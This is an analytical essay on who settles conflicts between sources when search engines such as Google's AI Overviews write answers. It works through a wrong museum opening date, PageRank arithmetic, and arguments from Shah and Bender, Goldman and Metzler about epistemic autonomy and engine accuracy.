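# Who decides between conflicting sources when search engines answer instead of listing links

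## What happens to a disagreement between sources when a list becomes an answer

For most of the web's history, search engines responded to a question with a ranked list of links to separate sources. The searcher opened some of the links, read the pages and put an answer together. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to offer answer engines, which retrieve web pages and write a single reply from them. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's conversational AI Mode work this way, as do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that have appeared above the links on many of its results pages since May 2024. In *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology writer John Delaney described the change as a transfer of work from the user to the software, which now does most of the sifting and combining of sources.

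Whether a search engine lists links or gives an answer matters little when the sources agree. When they disagree, a reader with a list decides which to believe, but a search engine that gives an answer makes that decision for the reader.

Google's AI Overview gave the wrong year when asked when Bob Marley's house in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum. The New York Times reported the error in April 2026 in an article on the accuracy of AI Overviews, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Marley, the reggae singer, bought the house at 56 Hope Road in 1975 and lived there until he died in 1981. His widow, Rita Marley, later turned it into a museum. The AI Overview gave the year as 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. A front-page photograph in the Daily Gleaner of 12 May, *Marley Museum Opens* (1986), shows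 the prime minister cutting the ribbon "yesterday".

The overview linked to three web pages. One was a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, with photographs from a visit but no opening date. Another was a travel blog, where Elle (2017) wrote in *Bob Marley Museum* that Rita Marley converted the property "six years later", counting from her husband's death, which implies 1987. The third was the Wikipedia article on the museum, which at the time gave both 1986 and 1987. The Times reported that the overview gave only one year, although its own sources conflicted.

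Nobody recorded the links that a searcher would have seen that day without the overview, but the relevant pages are easy to find, and they give conflicting dates. The Bob Marley Museum's official website has the same "six years later" as the blog, and *Bob Marley Museum*, a page by the Kingston hotel Jamaica Pegasus, gives 1987 outright. The evidence for 1986 includes a Miami Herald travel feature, which dates the public opening to 11 May 1986, and the Gleaner's photograph, which the National Library of Jamaica has put online. *A visit to Bob's house* (Hill, 2015), a feature for the same newspaper, places the decision to convert the house six years after Marley's death but dates the public opening to 11 May 1986, which would be before that decision.

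A hurried reader who followed the usually sound advice to go to the official source, and opened only the museum's website, would have left with 1987, the same wrong year that the overview gave. Counting pages would not have helped much, because the museum's website, the blog and Hill's feature share nearly the same phrase about Rita Marley and the six years, which suggests that one person's miscount was copied from page to page. But a reader who opened two or three links from the list had a fair chance of seeing two different years, and so a reason to look for a newspaper from 1986.

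A source conflict exists when two or more retrieved pages give answers to the same question that cannot all be true. The museum dates qualify. The house could have opened in 1986 and the conversion finished in 1987, but none of these pages gives that account, and Hill's version dates the decision itself to 1987. Silent resolution means giving one side of a source conflict as the answer without telling the reader that the sources disagree. This is a failure of disclosure, even when the answer is correct. If the overview had given only 1986, it would also have resolved the conflict silently, though correctly. Since the overviews in the Times's test were right about nine times in ten, most silent resolutions may well be correct and look harmless, but a reader has no way to tell them from the others.

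### From question to answer in five stages

Answer engines generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents for a question and a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, writes an answer from them. Google describes its version in an explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), and in a guide for website owners. Its systems first decide whether to write an answer. Google designed AI Overviews to appear only when confidence in the response is high, and not for highly sensitive or dangerous topics or for odd searches on which the web has little good material. They may also not appear for breaking news. Google does not list disagreement between sources as a reason to withhold an answer, though it might lower the confidence. If the systems go ahead, they produce the answer in roughly five stages, and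 a conflict between sources can end at any of them.

The engine first splits the question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In the guide, Google gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The fan-out might include searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. This step can already hide a conflict. Pages about herbicides and pages about chemical-free gardening may well disagree over whether to spray, but each search returns pages that mostly agree with each other, so the engine can present two groups of tips without showing that their sources disagree.

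The wording of a question, whether chosen by the searcher or by the model that rewrites it, could also favor some sources over others before the engine fetches any pages. Google warns in its explainer that asking why an iguana is a good pet and asking why it isn't may produce different answers. The museum pages that point to 1987 mostly use the verb "converted", while those with the right date refer to the museum opening. In the Times's paraphrase, the question was also about when the home was "converted". Google maintains that its systems understand synonyms, so the verb may have made no difference.

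Google next uses its core ranking systems, the same ones that order the links, to fetch pages from its index. It misses a page that disagrees with the others if that page is outside the index or ranks too low to fetch. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains that the overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same search. They infer that Google picks sources for its overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking. Fan-out suggests a simpler explanation, since a page can rank highly for one of the hidden sub-searches and poorly for the search that the user typed. Either way, a person who checks an overview against the links below it is often looking at different sources from the ones the engine used.

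The engine then has to pick out the relevant passages from the retrieved pages. Google discloses least about this step; the guide says only that its systems "review the specific information" on the pages. This may be the most delicate of the five steps for source conflicts, because a page can contradict itself. If a Wikipedia article gives two years and the engine extracts a sentence containing only one, the other is lost. In Hill's feature, the misleading sentence and the correct one are in neighbouring paragraphs. The scan of the Gleaner's front page, the best evidence of all, has two passages that must be read together, because the caption dates the ribbon-cutting to "yesterday" and the actual date is in the library's note at the foot of the scan. A system that kept the caption and dropped the note would have proof of the opening without the year.

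When pages give two different years for a museum's opening, the model can state either one or report both. Google designed AI Mode to present information neutrally and to avoid responses that might seem to take "a position on a disputed topic", though it concedes that where the vast majority of the web leans one way, the answer may too. That rule is meant for controversies, and an opening date is hardly one, so it may never apply when pages merely give different years. Google also trains AI Mode to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. The second aim doesn't help here, because there are pages that support each year.

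Google's system may generate a new response each time, and according to the Times report in the Miami Herald, the same question can get a correct answer once and an incorrect one seconds later. Two people could therefore ask about the museum on the same evening and receive different years, without either learning that the sources disagree. An answer can also be wrong when the sources don't conflict. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among its inductees, but stated that no record of his induction existed. Better handling of disagreement would not have prevented this error, because the system misreported its source.

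The links come last. Google says they lead to pages that support the information in the response, so if the system works as intended, a page that disagrees doesn't qualify for a link. In the museum case, the selection was loose enough to include the Wikipedia article, which gave both dates. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of them, so a careful reader can sometimes recover a lost disagreement from the links. But few readers click them; Delaney cites a Pew Research Center study in which just 1% of Google users who saw an AI Overview clicked a link inside it. Google keeps changing how links appear, and *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced another round of changes in May 2026.

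Outsiders can only narrow down where 1986 dropped out. The engine cited a page with both years, so 1986 was most likely lost when the system selected passages or when the model wrote the answer. But if the system adds some links after the text is written, the model may never have received the Wikipedia article, and the error would have occurred at an earlier stage.

### Ordering, choosing and vouching

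Arguments about search often treat as one three acts that the museum case separates. Ordering means deciding which source comes first. PageRank, Google's original method of scoring a page by the number and scores of the pages that link to it, did only this. The order influences what people read, but a list can put the museum's website above the Gleaner without committing anyone to the view that the museum has its own dates right. Choosing means taking one claim over another, such as writing 1987 instead of 1986. Vouching means taking responsibility for the choice, so that readers are entitled to rely on it and to complain if it turns out to be wrong.

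A printed encyclopedia orders its sources, chooses between them and vouches for the result. A ranked list only orders them and leaves the rest to the reader. Answer engines are harder to place because they choose between sources but only partly vouch for the answer. Google has said that overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and that top web results back them up, but the small print under each overview reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." A reader who follows that advice has to find other sources and compare them, which is the job that the ranked list left to readers. Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps people understand AI products, also told the Times that people should never trust one source and should compare what they get with another.

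An engine could also vouch for a description of the evidence without choosing between the claims in it. For example, it could tell the reader that the museum's website implies 1987 and that a newspaper from the week of the opening gives 1986.

For now, search engines usually still show the list of links under the answer, so users can see when the two conflict. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story implying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan was dead and asked Google when he had died. Google replied in its overview that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death. A Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding that death appeared directly beneath. Punwasi noticed the contradiction because the links were still on the screen. On a voice assistant, or in a chat window with the links collapsed, he would have received only the denial.

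### How many people now get answers this way

Most people who use an answer engine did not set out to. Google puts AI Overviews into ordinary search results. In *I/O 2026*, his May address to Google's developer conference, chief executive Pichai (2026) said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. AI Mode, which began as an optional experiment in March 2025, had passed 1 billion. By July Google had joined the two into what Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, called "one seamless Search experience". By late October Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Pichai said Google searches were growing year on year at their fastest rate in five years.

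Xu and colleagues' data give a better idea than user counts of how often an answer replaces a list. An AI Overview appeared on 13.7% of the searches they sampled, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. They sampled trending searches in the United States before the merger with AI Mode, so the true shares today are probably different and may be a good deal higher. The gap matters more than the average because people who ask a question, rather than typing a shop's name to get a link, may run into conflicting sources and are the most likely to receive a single answer. People are also writing longer queries. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reported Pichai's figure that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones.

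Sources conflict daily in the news, but relatively few people get news from AI chatbots so far. In the international survey behind Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), 10% of respondents had used one for news in the past week. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the previous figure as 7%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that only 4% of people always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Those percentages cover all respondents, most of whom do not get news from chatbots. Among chatbot users, the share is 42%, according to GIJN. That is far higher than Pew's 1% for the links inside overviews, but the 42% is self-reported and covers only news, on a tool people chose to open.

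### Three views of who should decide

There are three competing views on who should settle a conflict between sources. The first is that searchers should judge for themselves, and the engine should only rank the sources. The second is that the engine should decide, because it can go through far more pages than any person will and could in principle work out the year a museum opened better than a reader comparing a few pages. The third is a compromise in which the engine reports that the sources disagree, and about what, and the searcher chooses. The disagreement is partly about principles of autonomy and responsibility, but much of it is about facts. Leaving the decision to searchers is less attractive if people given a list never weighed the sources anyway. Trusting the engine requires that it choose between conflicting pages on sensible grounds and that the pages it cites support what it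 writes. Reporting the dispute is useful only if readers judge better when they can see the sources. Under any of these approaches, people may plant false claims on the web, and they may find either a list or an answer easier to manipulate. Someone must also be responsible for correcting a wrong year, or a more serious error, once it has reached millions of people.

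## The view that the searcher should weigh the sources

Even if searchers judge the sources themselves, the engine still has to rank the pages, and Google's original ranking method is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How PageRank orders two pages that disagree

In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described Google, then a research prototype at Stanford University with a database of about 24 million pages. Far more pages matched a typical search than anyone would read, and "junk results" often crowded out the good ones. Brin and Page borrowed a remedy from the study of academic citations. They treated a link from one page to another as a citation, and gave more weight to citations from pages that were themselves well cited. PageRank turns this idea into a score:

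PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages in the collection. The sum Σ runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. Every score depends on other scores, so a computer gives all the pages the same starting value and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

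Brin and Page explained the scores with an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links without ever going back. At each step the surfer follows one of the links on the page with probability d, or gets bored and jumps to a random page with probability 1 − d. A page's PageRank is the share of the time that the surfer spends there in the long run. (The 1998 paper has two slips here. It prints the first term as 1 − d without dividing by N, which makes the scores add up to N and not to one, as the text claims. It also describes d as the chance of getting bored, when in the formula d is the chance of carrying on.)

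Suppose the web has only four pages. Page X gives 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, and page Y gives 1987. Page A is a travel guide that links to both, and both link back to it. Page B is a personal page that links only to X, and no page links to B. With d at 0.85, the first term of the formula is 0.15/4, or 0.0375, which is the lowest score a page can have.

| Page | Links to | Year given | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
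|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | none | 0.25 | 0.4625 | 0.4625 |
| X | A | 1986 | 0.25 | 0.3563 | 0.2659 |
| Y | A | 1987 | 0.25 | 0.1438 | 0.2341 |
| B | X | none | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

A third round changes nothing, so the last column gives the final scores. Page Y gets half of A's score, so its own score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.4625/2 = 0.2341. Page X gets the same half plus all of B's score, so its score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.4625/2 + 0.0375) = 0.2659. The random surfer spends about 27% of the time on X and 23% on Y, so X, the page with 1986, ranks above Y, the page with 1987.

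That order is right, but the reason has nothing to do with the museum. The whole gap between X and Y comes from B's link to X, and nobody links to B. If B's owner had linked to Y instead, the scores would have swapped and put 1987 first. B's owner might have linked to X to complain about its date, and the formula would have counted the link the same way. PageRank orders the two claims by the links to the pages that contain them, without using the claims themselves.

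Google did use the text of pages for other purposes. The prototype matched the words of a search, factored in their closeness and type size, and treated the wording of a link as a description of the page it led to. Google has since added many more signals, partly because people learned to create links just to raise a score. The signals in the 1998 design help to find pages about the museum's opening, but none of them tests whether the year is right. For anyone who wants the searcher to decide, this is the right design because it leaves the question open.

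### Comparing sources as a way of learning

The fullest recent case for letting searchers compare sources themselves is *Situating Search* (2022), by the information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender, both of the University of Washington. The paper was a reply to a proposal by Donald Metzler and three colleagues at Google for a search system that would use a language model to answer questions as a human expert would. Shah and Bender noted that the proposal cited no evidence that anyone had asked for such a system, and called it "a technologist's dream".

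Part of Shah and Bender's case was technical and is now out of date. They argued that language models were the wrong kind of system for arithmetic or for reasoning about time, and that nothing in the proposed design would reliably connect an answer to the pages it cited. Language models now do both kinds of reasoning well, and answer engines fetch pages before they write. But Shah and Bender's more important objection, in their view, was that people get more out of a search than the answer. That objection would apply even to an engine that made no mistakes.

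Shah and Bender start from the information scientist Gary Marchionini's division of searches into lookup, learning and investigation. "How tall is Mount Fuji?" is a lookup. Someone who has climbed a different mountain and wants to know how to prepare for Fuji may not yet know what to ask, and what they read will change what they search for next. In their main example, a person at risk of losing their home types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list gives the searcher a chance to find out what sorts of help exist and who offers them. A paragraph based on one or two of those pages might contain good advice, but the searcher could not "build their own model of the space of possibilities".

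Shah and Bender's later article, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), calls the effort of comparing sources useful "friction". It gives people time to question what they are reading and to refine or withdraw their original question. Few searchers ask for this friction. The article cites a survey of more than 1,300 crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, in which 61% could not imagine a search engine that sacrificed speed for quality. The survey measured what people like, though, and people can learn from effort they would rather avoid.

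The argument from learning is weaker for the museum question. An opening date is a lookup, and Shah and Bender accept that a conversational system can be helpful for finding a known item. Someone who wants the year for a pub quiz has little need to learn how tourist websites copy one another. But nobody can tell beforehand which lookups involve conflicting sources. The museum question needs investigating once a second year turns up, and a reader who sees only one year has no reason to investigate.

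### Where a claim comes from

Where a claim comes from is also evidence about whether to believe it. Shah and Bender give the example of someone in the United States who searches for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. Many web pages invite "you" to call at any hour. In a ranked list, each number appears with the name of the organisation that runs the line, so the searcher might notice that the lines serve different people. An answer that gave one number without the name would omit what the searcher needs to tell whether the line serves them. Shah and Bender admit that the searcher could miss this difference in a list too.

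Every number is correct for the patients it serves, so the sources don't conflict. They only seem to when the names are missing. An engine that tried to find the one true number would be answering the wrong question, and a reader who could see the names might realise there was nothing to resolve.

Shortening a source can also reverse its meaning. In October 2021 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of Google's summary of a University of Utah page about seizures. The page listed actions under the words "Do not", but Google's software copied the list without those words, so things that nobody should do after a seizure appeared as advice. Google did not yet have AI Overviews, and the software was only extracting text. Anyone who opened the page would have seen the mistake, but as Shah and Bender point out, people in an emergency can't be expected to read that closely.

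Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He was writing about people, but a reader who finds two different opening dates on web pages has much the same problem. Some philosophers, among them Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that we have a default right to believe what others tell us unless we have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that this default doesn't help when two speakers disagree, because the listener can't believe both and has to find out something about the speakers. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby describing the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

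Goldman's argument shows what is wrong with silent resolution. A reader who sees both 1986 and 1987 loses the default right to believe either and needs to look for evidence. A reader who sees only 1987 seems entitled to believe it, but only because the engine has left out the reason for doubt.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. Most of these require the novice to know who the experts are. On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers who see a study's conclusion but not its sponsor can't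 take this possible bias into account.

Agreement between sources is easy to overrate, and Goldman uses probability to show why. Suppose that a reader thinks 1986 and 1987 equally likely, and then finds a page that gives 1987. If such a page is three times as likely to give 1987 when that year is right as when it is wrong, the odds on 1987 become 3 to 1. A second page of the same quality, written independently, multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 1. But if the second page copied the first, it would have given 1987 either way. It multiplies the odds by one, and they stay at 3 to 1. In general, the second page multiplies the odds by

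P(S₂ | S₁, H) / P(S₂ | S₁, not H)

where H is the claim that the museum opened in 1987, and S₁ and S₂ stand for the first and second pages giving that year. The ratio has to be greater than one for the second page to add anything. A page doesn't have to copy every time to be worthless as confirmation. If it would repeat the first page's claim 40% of the time whether the claim was true or false, the ratio is still one.

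The museum pages that repeat one another's wording about the six years may therefore count as little more than one source. A reader who has them open can notice the shared phrase and discount the repetition. An answer that reported only that several sources give 1987 would have hidden that phrase. PageRank has the same problem, since ten bloggers who link to a page because they read one another all add to its score.

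Goldman allows that a second source can add evidence if its author critically considered the first source's reasons before agreeing. A blogger who looked for a newspaper from 1986 before repeating the date would meet this condition. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that judging a claim by how many sources agree is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. If Coady is right, repetition sometimes adds evidence, and a reader would be wrong to ignore every copied page.

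### How much independence a reader needs

The arguments about learning and provenance rest on an ideal that philosophers call epistemic autonomy. People have it to the extent that they base their beliefs on reasons they have judged for themselves and do not simply adopt someone else's conclusions. The ideal is unattainable in a strict form, because nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson does not have the expert's reasons.

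Goldman thought this overlooked a possibility. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons can still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival. The view that searchers should decide requires only this modest kind of autonomy. A reader who wants to know when the museum opened can see that one year comes from a newspaper printed the morning after the opening and the other from someone's later count of the years, and can prefer the newspaper without searching an archive in Kingston.

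The museum is an easy case, however. Goldman presumes that a novice can't check much of a typical expert's argument, and he warns that a skilled debater can sound better informed than a real authority. A reader who can tell a newspaper from a travel blog may not know which of two drug trials was better designed. Asking people to weigh sources therefore makes most sense where they already know how to judge the evidence. In medicine they often don't, yet Shah and Bender use a medical example, taken from another research team, to show the danger of a single confident answer. Someone on the painkiller OxyContin asks a chatbot how many drinks they can have that evening. If the reply is wrong and the person can't easily check the source, they could come to serious harm.

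Readers also differ in how well they can use a list. Shah and Bender ask how search results would work for young children, for people with limited literacy who use voice interfaces, and for experts searching outside their own field. A study they cited in 2024 counts against the plain list. It asked 89 adults with varying levels of health literacy to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Among those with low health literacy, 33% succeeded when a conversational program guided their searches, and none succeeded with an ordinary search engine alone. This shows that some searchers need help finding information before they can weigh it. It doesn't refute the case for letting searchers decide, because the program helped people search and did not choose between conflicting sources for them.

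### Keeping other views within reach

A list can also preserve a view that most pages reject, which matters when the majority is wrong or the question itself contains a mistake. In 2021, someone who asked Google for the ugliest language in India got an answer box naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google's software had found a page that made the claim and presented it as the answer. Shah and Bender argue that answering such a question at all accepts its premise that there is an ugliest language. In a list, the same page would have appeared as one website's opinion, and the reader could have looked for others.

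Shah and Bender acknowledge that lists can be unfair. They draw on the scholar Safiya Noble, who documented how searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography, and they accept that readers may take a page of stereotypes as an accurate picture of the world. They argue only that a reader looking at separate results can ask where each one came from and what is missing, whereas a single answer with no identifiable speaker gives them no "toe-holds" for such questions. Bender (2024), in *Information Access as a Public Good*, applied the same criticism to Google's AI Overviews in the month they appeared, and treated their early errors as a symptom of a deeper problem with using chatbots to find information.

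Someone can accept these criticisms of answer engines and still think that a list of links leaves too much work to the reader. Shah and Bender call systems "clearly insufficient" if they let people who spread misinformation rise in the results to appear beside credible sources. They think a notice saying "sources disagree" would not be enough, because readers also need to know how much support each side has and what sort of documents it comes from. They want search tools that help people tell sources apart, and they suggest that society could run such tools as a public service.

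### Whether a ranking has already made the choice

One objection is that ranked lists never left the decision to the searcher. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that people were only willing to look at the "first few tens of results", and few people today go on to a second page. In the four-page web, a searcher who opens only the higher of the two dated pages finds 1986. If B had linked to Y, the same searcher would have found 1987. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* describes search engines as gatekeepers that decide what to show, what to put first and what to leave out, often without transparency. If that is right, ordering sources differs little in practice from choosing between them, and an answer engine does what ranked lists already did.

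How far the objection succeeds depends partly on what a high position in the results means. In 2012 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that search engines act as stand-in experts. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), a reply to Simpson, questioned whether a search engine is an expert at all, or testifies to anything. In *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, Habgood-Coote frames the choice as between a source of testimony and a relevance filter. If the engine is only a filter, a top ranking means that the page is relevant, and the claims on it are its author's. But a searcher may well treat the top result as though Google had asserted it. Google encouraged this when it began to put extracted answers above the links. Shah and Bender argue in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* that Google was then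 asking people to trust its software as a source of information, and no longer just as a way of finding sources.

Shah and Bender accept much of the objection, conceding that searchers give up some control when an algorithm comes between them and the documents, and may not understand why the engine returned those pages in that order. They reply that searchers keep enough control to "question the outcomes, and find alternatives". Anyone who distrusts an ordering can skip the first result, open the fourth, or search again in different words. But when an answer leaves out a source, searchers cannot correct the omission unless they first suspect that the source exists.

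This is a good reply for results near the top of the list. It is much weaker for a page in ninetieth place, which hardly anyone will reach, and it fails for a page outside the index, which is missing from both the list and the answer. Answer engines also give readers some way to check an answer when they link to their sources. The overview with the wrong museum date linked to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Shah and Bender acknowledge that showing the source documents reduces the risk somewhat, although they expect an appealing summary to discourage people from opening them. The other year is therefore easier to find from a list, where it may take one more click. Someone reading an answer has to doubt it first, without any prompt from the text, and then make the same click.

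Making sources easier to check only helps people who are willing to check them. If most searchers open the first result and believe it, they are about as unlikely to notice the conflict over the museum's date with a list as with an overview. How often searchers did this is an empirical question. Even if most did, a searcher who opened the museum's website from a list and left with 1987 would at least know that the year came from the museum.

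## The view that the engine should settle the question

Someone who asks when a museum opened usually just wants the year. If a search engine can work out the year, a list of links that leaves the person to compare sources seems incomplete. Google acted on this idea long before it had language models that could write an answer.

### From answer boxes to "one true answer"

Some of Google's direct answers are calculations, such as converting dollars to pounds. Others come from the Knowledge Graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". Edison's credit is disputed, because the English inventor Joseph Swan demonstrated a similar lamp at about the same time, and others had made electric lamps decades earlier. An entry in this form that names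 Edison cannot include the dispute.

To make a featured snippet, Google's software extracts a passage from an ordinary web page and places it in a box above the links, as it did with the page that insulted Kannada. Danny Sullivan, the founder of Search Engine Land, objected in *Google's "One True Answer" problem* (2017) that Google was presenting one result as if it were the very best answer. Google had recently listed several American presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, with no conclusive evidence against any of them. Fortune (2017) reported on another box containing the claim that the disappearance of the dinosaurs was a myth designed to indoctrinate children. Sullivan blamed bad selections by Google's algorithms rather than political bias, since the errors offended both sides.

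Some critics wanted Google to judge sources more, and to do it better. A post on the blog Hapgood (2017) compared Google to *Family Feud*, the American game show in which contestants guess the most common survey answers, whether or not they are true. The post called for Google to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones and try to give true answers. A plain list of links could fail just as badly as a snippet. According to Poynter (2017), until Google changed its algorithm in late 2016, people who asked whether the Holocaust happened had been getting a denial from a white supremacist website as a top result, a page that hardly anyone would want searchers to evaluate without help.

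By then many people expected Google to be right. In a follow-up article for Search Engine Land, *A deep look at Google's biggest-ever search quality crisis*, Sullivan wrote of people and publications that had "bought into the idea" that they could Google anything and get the right answer. Google kept the boxes and, in April 2017, improved the tool for reporting errors in them.

### The search engine as a domain expert

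Metzler and colleagues, whose proposal Shah and Bender were answering, accepted that a list suits someone who is shopping or looking for a particular home page. For other questions, they saw ranking as a symptom of a system that gives people a selection of possible answers, which puts "a rather significant cognitive burden" on them. They argued that people would like to consult an expert but often turn to a search engine instead.

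Metzler and colleagues used "domain expert" to mean a system that produces results as good as a human expert's. By this definition, a system could be an expert in medicine without understanding it, provided its answers were good enough. The language models of 2021 fell short of this standard. Metzler and colleagues called them "dilettantes" because they wrote fluently but made things up, and couldn't point to the documents that supported their claims.

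The proposed remedy was to abolish the index, the table a search engine uses to look up which pages contain which words. A single model would learn how words relate to documents as well as to one another. It could then write an answer and cite supporting documents, much as a good Wikipedia article does for each statement. The paper was a research proposal, not a plan for a Google product. AI Overviews and AI Mode are meant to do much the same thing, but they still use the index.

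Metzler and colleagues also say that a good answer should draw on authoritative sources and use terms the reader understands. Where possible, it should tell the reader whether the information comes from a primary source and, if not, name the primary source. In the museum case, an overview that met this last standard would have pointed to the Gleaner of 12 May 1986, and few readers would have needed to compare sources.

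### What the argument needs

The argument for letting the engine decide starts from the fact that people already rely on doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias for claims they can't check. Most people lack the time or skill to compare sources on most questions, and an engine can go through far more pages. If it is accurate enough, people who accept its answers should have more true beliefs than people who work from a list of links.

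People clearly depend on testimony, but the argument also requires that the engine deserve that kind of trust when its sources disagree. Goldman's default right to believe sources no longer applies in that case, so trust in the engine's answer must rest on how it chose between them, not only on the trust they had.

The argument that readers lack the time and skill to resolve conflicts between sources is stronger for drug trials than for museum dates, which most people could sort out given the time. Readers therefore need the engine's judgement most on difficult technical questions, but experts often disagree on these, and the engine may have no settled answer to give.

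Reading more pages helps only if the extra pages add evidence, which copies rarely do. An engine could be very good at noticing copies, since software can check a hundred pages for a shared phrase in moments. But it has to look for them, and the best evidence has to be available to it. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page can appear in AI features only if its site is included in them through Google's Search Console tool. A newspaper archive that isn't included could rank among the links and never appear in the answer.

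The requirement that the engine be "accurate enough" is the hardest to pin down, because published accuracy figures are usually averages. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a test of 4,326 Google searches by the AI company Oumi, which found the answers 91% accurate in February 2026, a result that Google disputes. When early AI Overviews drew ridicule, Google (2024) replied with another average, that their accuracy was on par with that of featured snippets. An average combines two different rates:

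average accuracy = (1 − c) · A + c · D

Here c is the share of questions on which sources conflict, A is the engine's accuracy when sources agree, and D is its accuracy when they conflict. The argument about who should settle conflicts depends on D.

Suppose that sources conflict on 10 of every 100 questions and that the engine answers 91 correctly. It could be right on all 90 questions where the sources agree and on only one of the 10 where they conflict, or it could make all nine mistakes where they agree and be right on all 10 where they conflict. An average of 91% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on the conflicting questions (D) from 10% to 100%. If accuracy where the sources agree (A) is 96%, D is 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from choosing between two dates at random.

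The engine also has to do better than the reader would on the same questions. A reader who could pick the right source 60% of the time would get six of the 10 conflicting questions right, compared with 4.6 for an engine with a D of 46%. Yet overruling the engine on those 10 would raise the reader's total only from 91 to 92.4 out of 100. A defender of the engine could fairly say that this isn't worth 10 investigations, especially as the reader doesn't know which 10 questions to investigate. That is a good reason to let the engine settle museum dates for a pub quiz, but a poor one for drug doses, because counting true beliefs treats a wrong dose as no worse than a wrong year.

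### How Google says it chooses and checks

In November 2026, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* gave website owners a new account of the company's method. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduced the part on choosing links. Google first checks that the ranked results are relevant, then gives the model snippets from them as the basis for the overview. The museum's second year could have dropped out at this stage, before the model wrote anything.

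Google calls the linking of supporting pages "corroboration", a word that usually suggests independent evidence. In Google's sense, a blog that gives the year as 1987 corroborates that year even if its author copied it. Google chooses which supporting links to display by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources". Diverse sources can still agree, so a reader may not see a page that gives the other year.

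Robby Stein, who works on Google's AI search products, spoke more candidly about conflicts in a CNN podcast that the trade site Search Engine Roundtable transcribed in *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026). He gave the example of a product review that contradicts the manufacturer and asked, "So what do you do?" He answered that Google had spent 25 years studying which information is trustworthy and which links are useful, but he didn't offer a rule for choosing between the review and the manufacturer.

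Stein also said the overviews draw on information that people found very helpful for the same question in the past. That is a reasonable guide for a recipe or a repair, because people soon find out whether the advice worked. But if a museum opened in 1986, someone who reads that it opened in 1987 will probably never find out that the year is wrong, and may be just as satisfied as someone who read the correct year.

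Google's systems also check answers before displaying them, and the company continues to evaluate answers afterwards. In its 2025 explainer, Google describes testing AI Overviews before launch with its search quality raters and with people who deliberately tried to make the system fail. According to Stein, staff run many types of question through the system, treat a confused answer as a "loss", and try to work out why the engine used a particular link. He also said the newer models increasingly verify their own work. Users can report errors with a thumbs-down button.

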